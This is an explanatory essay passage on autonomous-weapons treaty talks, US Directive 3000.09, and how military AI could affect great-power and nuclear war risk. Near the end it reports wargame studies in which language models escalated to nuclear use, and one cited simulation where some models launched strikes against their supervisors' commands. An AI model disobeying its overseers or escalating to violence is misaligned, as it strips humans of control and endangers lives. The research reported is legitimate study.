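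The history of chemical weapons suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons could help somewhat. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had no military supply to steal or buy, so it had to make its own gas, which was impure. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly reduce the number of finished weapons for sale. But anyone can copy software for free, and the cameras and processors have thousands of civilian uses, so a ban would do less to stop small attacks than to stop large arsenals.

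These weapons matter for the long-run future mainly because they can be used on a large scale and, unlike soldiers, would not refuse orders to kill. Together, these features could help a small group kill or subdue a population. The spread of these weapons to armed groups matters less here, since a few hundred drones cannot conquer the world, though an attack by such a group might start a larger war. The arguments from dignity and responsibility do not depend on the distant future, because someone could think it wrong for a machine to decide who dies whatever they expected to happen to humanity.

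### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict and limit, and restricting all others. The ban on anti-personnel weapons would cover any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. It would apply to a drone that looks for anyone carrying a rifle but not to one that looks for tanks, even though tanks have crews.

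Under the restrictions, the remaining weapons could attack only objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that soldiers use for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be full of commuters by the time a drone finds it. A tank is very unlikely to switch to civilian use. In its 2021 position, the ICRC also called for limits on where, for how long and on what scale such weapons operate, and for human supervisors who can switch them off in time.

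Under this scheme, a ship could still shoot down missiles automatically, which meets the objection that some defenses must act faster than a person can. A Ukrainian drone could hunt for military vehicles in a limited area, but probably not for civilian tanker trucks carrying army fuel. Ukraine would give up valuable targets by accepting that rule, because many of an army's supplies travel in vehicles that look civilian.

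The United States argues that existing law is enough. That law prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and it requires states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review the legality of every new weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that armies can obey the same general rule very differently. One might approve each target, while another approves an area of a hundred square kilometres and lets the weapon choose targets within it. States have added a specific ban to a general rule before. The law of war already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when states agreed in 1995 to a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. The protocol gave soldiers and manufacturers a clear rule, and no army has used such lasers on a large scale.

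A new protocol on autonomous weapons would not stop a pilot from bombing a market by remote control. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. The UN convention under which states have discussed autonomous weapons also applies to armed conflicts, not to policing riots. The part of the ICRC's draft most relevant to lasting repression is its ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". The ban covers development as well as use, which would make it harder for a government to keep such weapons for use against its own citizens.

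### Could anyone check?

Perhaps the best practical argument against a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify, so a state that obeyed might lose to one that cheated. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical. An inspector could examine the software, but a government would not want to show its rivals how its weapons recognise targets, and soldiers could install a different version an hour after the inspector left.

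In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud suggested a partial way to check compliance with a ban. An army would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the video and the operator's command, and would publish only a short code calculated from it. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but investigators who later obtained the record could detect any alteration, because an altered record would produce a different code. An army could then prove that a person had approved a particular strike. The scheme does not help much if an army never registers the attack, or if it complies with the ban for years while keeping autonomous software ready for a major war.

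States have sometimes accepted weapons treaties that they could not verify well. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it. Most other governments seem to have had little wish to cheat, because they did not think the weapons useful. Governments think autonomous drones are useful, so they would have more reason to break a treaty on them. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people may be somewhat easier to police than a rule about human judgement, since investigators can learn from wreckage and victims that a weapon targets people, but rarely who approved the attack.

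### Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on these weapons. It replaced a 2012 version and does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires "appropriate" human judgement, but American officials have explained that a person need not approve every target. It can be enough for someone to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

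Testers must check that a system works as expected in realistic conditions, and designers must reduce the chance and consequences of failures. Anyone who authorises or operates the system must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review if the military need is urgent.

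Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by destroying incoming missiles and other equipment. An American drone that locked on to a truck its pilot had chosen would therefore be exempt, but the same drone would need review if it searched for trucks by itself. When the Pentagon revised the directive, it added a flowchart to help officials apply these distinctions and a working group to advise them, but it imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

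A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by late November, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole kill chain. This would address a weakness of the present categories, which would not count any weapon as autonomous if a machine proposed a thousand targets and a tired analyst approved each in seconds. Just Security agrees that people confuse the existing terms but thinks clearer definitions would help more than an overhaul.

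Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true because the doctrine is about the future, but the official's assurance would not prevent a change of policy. Senator Mark Kelly has tried to put a firmer limit into law by adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

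### Thirteen years of talks

Stop Killer Robots began campaigning in 2013, and governments started discussing autonomous weapons the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. It works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president asked for a new treaty by 2026, and the CCW's member states responded by telling a group of governmental experts to work on possible elements of an agreement until 2026.

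Campaigners suspected that the long timetable was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly took it up anyway, and its votes have been lopsided:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
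| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In 2025, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. In October 2026, all the 2025 opponents except Burundi voted no again, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

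The 163 votes in 2026 were cast in the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament before the full Assembly decides. The full Assembly usually votes in December, so it had not yet voted when the CCW met in November. A fairer comparison is with the same committee's vote a year earlier, when Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 in favour. Support had grown a little even though the new text went further, calling for negotiations where the Assembly in 2025 had asked states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

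The experts reached consensus on a set of elements but did not decide whether they should be binding. The elements include a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and rules on testing and human control. The ICRC accepted the text as a basis for negotiation but regretted that it lacked a ban on targeting people and that the experts had dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

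### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. Before the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The ICRC and campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year. The United States had offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

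Advocacy groups cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* said Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. Russia had also fought over procedure to stop the European Union from condemning its war in Ukraine at the conference. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of the proposed negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, supporting a binding treaty "when the conditions have matured".

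Ukraine relies on AI-guided drones to survive, yet it was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It evidently does not think every possible treaty would disarm it, although it may also have expected Russia to block one.

The talks ran through the night and ended on the morning of 21 November with a compromise. The experts will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, then recommend what legal form it should take. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.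 Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Both descriptions are fair. After years of discussing the elements of an instrument, the CCW has agreed to write one. But the United States and Russia will have the same veto in 2028 as in 2026, and nothing in the mandate gives them a new reason to change their minds.

### The landmine precedent

Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly, and governments have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited every willing government to draft a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, and 122 signed it in December 1997. After the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to start negotiations on a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway began a similar process,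 and states adopted a treaty in 2008. No single government could veto either treaty, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither.

The landmine treaty seems to have done a lot of good even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. Some of that fall came from wars ending and from clearance that might have happened anyway. Legal manufacture and trade also shrank, partly because the treaty made mines disreputable. The treaty banning cluster munitions is less encouraging, since Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons and the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023.

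Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than anti-personnel mines were. Campaigners against mines could show thousands of children who had lost legs, whereas there are very few confirmed victims of weapons that chose their own targets. Most armies could also manage without anti-personnel mines in 1997, but many now expect autonomy to be central to how they fight.

The value of a treaty without the great powers depends on its purpose. It could protect people in the countries that joined from their own governments, make it harder for manufacturers to sell to armed groups, and express a shared view about human dignity. It would do much less about a war between great powers, or about a great power that used a vast drone force against its own population, because those governments would not have signed.

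The landmine treaty is also losing members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. They could not lay new minefields immediately, because they had to give six months' notice and had destroyed their old stocks. A country that abandoned a ban on autonomous drones might need only a software update to make its ordinary drones autonomous.

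## Does military AI make a great-power war more likely?

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states fear a Russian attack, which could bring in the United States. Great powers have not fought each other directly since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea in the early 1950s. Armies have had modern AI for only a few years, so no statistics can show whether it has made a great-power war more or less likely. People who argue about it rely on older wars and crises, bargaining theory and, more recently, games in which language models play national leaders.

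### Robots in place of soldiers

Military AI could make it politically easier to start a war, because a leader who sends machines to fight has fewer deaths to explain at home. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. If that pattern held today, a president who used robots to cut casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 would have about 15 points more support, which could be enough to continue an unpopular war.

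This applies more to small wars than to great-power wars. Robots at the front would not protect people in Los Angeles or Shanghai if the fighting turned nuclear, and even a drone war over Taiwan would put crewed ships and airbases within range of missiles. Some governments also tolerate heavy losses. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine after hundreds of thousands of casualties.

Machines can also make a clash easier to stop. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals playing through a crisis retaliated less forcefully when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed plane.

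Leaders who expect a mild reaction to drones may send them where they would never send a pilot. If drones triple the number of clashes and make each one a quarter as likely to lead to war, the overall risk falls by a quarter. If each clash is instead half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk rises by half. Nobody has good estimates of how much drones change the number of clashes or the chance that each one leads to war.

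### Accidents at machine speed

If China and the United States both patrolled the Taiwan Strait with autonomous boats, a Chinese boat could misread a turn as an attack and fire. The American boats could fire back within a second, drones could join in, and dozens of vessels could sink before an admiral on either side knew anything had happened. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines dangers of this kind. The prospect of such fast fighting can do harm before any machine fires, because a commander who expects to lose within minutes has a reason to shoot first or to hand decisions to software earlier than he would like.

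Stock markets have had accidents like this. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. A five-second pause on a futures exchange helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Nobody could pause a naval battle between two countries in this way unless both had built the pause into their weapons.

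Much more has to happen before an accidental clash becomes a war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, did not retaliate. Pakistani leaders had time to work out what had happened, and they were not expecting an invasion. The same mistake would be much more dangerous in a crisis where each side already thought the other was about to attack, and more dangerous still if it automatically triggered the launch of hundreds of weapons.

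Much also depends on what militaries let the machines do. A ship's automatic guns that only shoot down incoming missiles cannot start the exchange in the Taiwan Strait, which requires software with permission to fire at the boat or base that an attack came from. Commanders have reason to withhold that permission because they dislike weapons they cannot control, but they may feel less able to do so if they believe the enemy has already granted it.

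### Finding the hidden missiles

If Russia could destroy every American nuclear weapon in a surprise attack, the American threat to retaliate would not deter it. Nuclear states therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or on trucks that move around. During the Cold War, a truck in a forest was fairly safe because analysts had few images and little time to search them. With enough satellites, the kind of software that finds fuel trucks in Ukraine could search a whole country for missile launchers. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making it harder to protect missiles by hiding them.

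But an attacker has to find nearly all of a rival's launchers. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. It then has about a 35 per cent chance of destroying all of them if the rival has ten. If the rival has a hundred, the chance is about 0.003 per cent, and on average ten would survive to fire back. So a small arsenal such as North Korea's is much more exposed than Russia's. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that reveals one launcher may reveal every launcher of the same type.

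A country that fears this threat can react dangerously even if its missiles are safe. It may build more missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, though fear of better sensors is only one possible reason. A fearful country may also plan to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack, in which case a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

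Cyber attacks add to the problem, because nuclear forces need working communications to receive orders. A hacker who breaks into a command network to spy gains much the same access as one who plans to disable it, so the victim may not be able to tell the two apart. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to integrate nuclear communications into its wider command network. This could make such misunderstandings worse. If China attacked the network to blind American aircraft over Taiwan, Washington might conclude that Beijing was preparing a nuclear strike.

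Submarines are the main reason to doubt that AI will take away the ability to retaliate. An attacker would have to track every missile submarine at once and sink them all within minutes, relying largely on sound because seawater blocks radar and most light. Defenders can also use AI to hide their missiles. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception at least as much as detection, for example by making decoys more convincing. The United States and Russia therefore have little reason to fear a disarming strike soon, but China and North Korea have more because they depend more on land-based missiles.

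### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how this can lead to war between rational governments. Suppose two states dispute a region worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide however they like. One of them would win a war now with probability 0.5, but in ten years with probability only 0.2, because its rival is building better military AI. War inflicts losses of 0.1 on each side.

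Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to both the declining state and its rival, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave each more than 0.4. In ten years, though, the rival would win with probability 0.8. War would then be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the rival, and it would concede at most 0.3 to avoid it. The rival may sincerely promise today to leave the declining state 0.45, but no court can enforce that promise once the rival is strong. The declining state attacks because fighting now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth at most 0.3, even though the war wastes 0.2 that the two could have shared.

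In this model, the declining state attacks if the fall in its chance of winning is larger than the two sides' costs of war added together:

0.5 − 0.2 > 0.1 + 0.1

The rival could prevent the war by handing over something now that would be hard to retake, such as a fortified island. The prospect of larger losses would also prevent it. If each side stood to lose 0.2 by fighting, war now would be worth 0.3, while waiting could bring as much as 0.4. Nuclear weapons push the losses far above that, which is probably the best reason to think that great powers would tolerate a shift in the balance of power.

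That reason is weaker if leaders believe the shift threatens their country's survival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AGI. If governments think AGI would let its owner dominate the world, they have an incentive to attack before a rival gets it. The incentive is strongest if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI this way. The paper questions whether winning the race would bring complete domination, but a government could go to war in the mistaken belief that it would.

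Uncertainty about AI progress makes such a war less likely. If the balance never shifts, the declining state in the example expects to keep half the region peacefully. If it puts the chance of a shift at 30 per cent, it expects waiting to leave it with 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44 of the region, which is better than attacking, so it waits. It attacks only if it thinks the shift is more likely than not. Leaders who have heard confident predictions about AI for years may never become that sure, unless a rival announces a breakthrough or spies report one.

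Governments facing a rival that was growing stronger have sometimes chosen to attack early and sometimes held back. In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming, which they expected to happen in 1917. In the late 1940s the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew the Soviet Union was working on its own, but it did not attack. A worried government also has options short of invasion, such as sabotaging the rival's AI projects, and some strategists want states to threaten such sabotage openly.

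### War games played by language models

Armed forces have begun to use language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes of this kind. One is Thunderforge, for which the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The Pentagon wants language models to draft operations plans and test courses of action in simulated battles, at first for its Indo-Pacific and European commands. A model that tends to escalate could influence a crisis through the options it gives a commander, even if the commander makes every decision.

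*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, a single model controlled eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. Most escalated even when the game began peacefully, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones. Companies have also long since replaced all five models.

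The most alarming results come from Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of the games it played.

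| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 comes from two games, and it did not choose all-out war in either. Payne had programmed occasional accidents that replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and in both games an accident turned a limited nuclear attack or a final warning into full-scale war. The opponent could not see that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

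Payne's rules help to explain these results. Each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had acted more aggressively, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both players chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Some prompts also told a player that its opportunity might not come again, so it is not very surprising that every game about a shift in power contained arguments for acting quickly. A person trying to win under these rules might well use nuclear weapons too. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings statistically.

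A much larger test gave milder results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear-policy situations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Scale AI, which helped write the study, sells language models to the Pentagon, but the researchers have released their questions and the answers for others to check.

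Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, and the decisions were independent, about 47 per cent of 31-decision games would include nuclear use. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a small tendency to escalate in single answers is not very reassuring.

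The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A model that changes its advice about nuclear threats when asked the same question again is of little use to a president. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

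Only one of the best-known experiments directly compares models with human experts. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models did. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether people would be more careful with nuclear weapons than Payne's models were. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but leaders in real crises know that they and their families could die, a risk that players in a war game don't face.

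A model's behaviour in a game may be a poor guide to the advice it would give in a crisis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game, where launching destroyed the opponent and won the game. Jensen and colleagues also report from this work that some models recommend a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

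Users can reduce escalation with simple instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. The paper concludes that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But it tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that surrendered everything would have scored well. An officer who wanted aggressive options could also give the model the opposite instruction.

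These games are good evidence that a model's advice could depend on which company made it, how an officer worded the question and whether there was a deadline. We can learn much less from them about how often a model would recommend escalation in practice, or whether a leader would follow its advice.

### Who may launch a nuclear weapon?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

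At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no inspections and no definition of human control. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president could keep the Lima promise and still start a nuclear war by mistake, if he decided to launch after an AI system wrongly reported an attack.

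A government can easily make such a promise, since leaders have good reason to keep the power to launch for themselves. But a leader who fears that an enemy's first strike would kill him may want a system that can retaliate without him. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, though people who worked on it have said that a crew in a bunker still had to give the final order. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. Such systems could therefore appeal to a government that wants its threats to frighten an enemy.

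AI agents might also disobey their operators. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. No nuclear state is known to have given a language model the power to launch weapons. Continuing to withhold that power would remove this danger, but not the danger of bad warnings or bad advice.

### Better warnings and better checks

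AI could also help leaders avoid a war they do not want. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Software that compared satellite, radar and other data within seconds might have shown him that no other sensor had detected a launch.

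A second warning system can greatly help leaders tell a real nuclear attack from a false alarm. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects nearly every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. When it sounds the alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 per cent. If a second, independent system of the same quality also sounds the alarm, the chance rises above 99.9 per cent. If only the first system sounds the alarm, leaders can be almost certain that the alarm is false.

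That benefit disappears if the two systems make the same mistakes, which they might if they were trained on similar data. Nobody has recorded a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed enemy, so engineers would have to train the software largely on simulations, without knowing how it would respond to something unfamiliar. The automation bias that affects analysts could also affect duty officers. Petrov rightly doubted his machine, but his successor might find it harder to doubt a system that had been right for twenty years.

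Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so software that did ten minutes of analysis in one minute would give a president nine more minutes to telephone Moscow. But the president could also launch sooner. AI-assisted warning is therefore most helpful to a country whose missiles can survive an attack, because it can wait before deciding whether to launch.

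Verification could reduce the fears that lead to arms races. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutron emissions to tell banned Soviet SS-20s from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, so each side now depends more on its own satellites. Software could search satellite images for new silos and missile factories much faster than people can. Counting silos is fairly harmless, since both sides know where most of them are, but software that can count mobile launchers can also show an attacker where to aim, which would make retaliation less certain.

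### Somebody to call

When machines clash by mistake, each government needs to learn quickly that the other did not intend an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from provoking each other. Governments could agree on similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft, such as limits on how close they may approach.

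China has been hard for the United States to reach in a crisis. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart. China has also sometimes suspended military talks to show displeasure, which reduces contact when the two sides most need it.

The newest channel is for AI incidents. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set it up and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They planned their next exchange by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The announcements do not show whether anyone in Beijing would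 answer if autonomous boats began shooting in the Taiwan Strait.

A simple experiment offers some support for keeping such channels open. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game in which each side could attack or do nothing. Attacking a peaceful opponent brought the best result, and being attacked while doing nothing brought the worst. War broke out in 65 per cent of games with two players and 81 per cent with three. When the players knew which round would be the last, every game ended in war, because no player had a reason to keep the peace in that round and so each had a reason to strike before it. When two players did not know when the game would end, letting them send each other messages reduced the share of games with a war to 42.5 per cent.

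Chupilkin warns against applying these figures directly to states, and the payoffs leave out the possibility of mutual destruction. Still, the messages prevented about a third of the wars even though they were not binding. In most of the remaining wars, one side attacked while the other was still keeping the peace.

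## Could one war change civilisation's course for good?

Japan and West Germany lost millions of people and much of their biggest cities in the Second World War, yet by 1960 both were richer than before the war. Countries can recover from terrible destruction, so anyone who thinks one war could change civilisation's course permanently has to explain why recovery would fail or would not matter. A war might kill everyone, or cause a collapse so deep that the survivors never rebuilt. It might leave one victor in control of the whole world. Or civilisation might survive with weaker institutions and less cooperation, which would make later disasters more likely.

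### How large do wars get?

Historians have recorded 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years. Half of them killed fewer than about 8,000 soldiers, but the Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle. There have been few large wars since 1945. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines whether the world has become more peaceful or has just been lucky.

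A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), explains the test. Clauset assumed that wars break out at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, in which huge events are rare but much less rare than intuition suggests. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the fitted curve is roughly:

chance of at least *x* battle deaths ∝ *x*^−0.53

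In a power law fitted to war deaths, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset notes that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

This model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. It also suggests that the relative peace since 1945 is not unusual. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, but 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. This relative peace would have to continue until about 2100 before statisticians could rule out chance by their usual standard.

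That doesn't prove the danger has stayed the same, because with so few large wars to study, the test could detect a dramatic change but would easily miss a moderate one. The world's population has also grown. The battle deaths of the Second World War were about 0.7 per cent of humanity then and would be about 0.2 per cent now, so a war of the same size would do less damage to the species as a whole.

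The political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured the size of wars relative to population in *Only the Dead* (2019). He put the chance of a war that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle, or at least 70 million people, at about 13 per cent per century, according to the Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019). Extending Clauset's curve to 70 million deaths gives about 23 per cent. The two estimates differ by nearly a factor of two even though both men used the same dataset and a war of that size would be only about four times larger than any on record.

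Extending the curve to eight billion deaths gives about a 2 per cent chance of extinction per century, but this estimate is very unreliable. Eight billion is nearly 500 times the largest figure in the data, and other curves, such as the log-normal, fit past wars about as well but predict far fewer enormous ones. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the EA Forum, rejects deaths per war as the measure and instead uses the share of humanity that wars kill each year, which makes extinction look vastly less likely. Critics reply that a probability so close to zero is a reason to doubt the model.

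*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) analysed yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars mostly become large by escalating, not by starting big or lasting unusually long. Each further year of fighting carries a risk of about 10 per cent that the yearly death toll will roughly double, and a 1 per cent risk that it will grow tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but the researchers saw no such tendency in wars between states. The study can't rule out that a much larger war between states would subside long before it killed everyone, as armies ran short of soldiers and governments lost the will to fight, because it covered only 18 such wars that lasted more than a year, and none came anywhere near killing a tenth of humanity.

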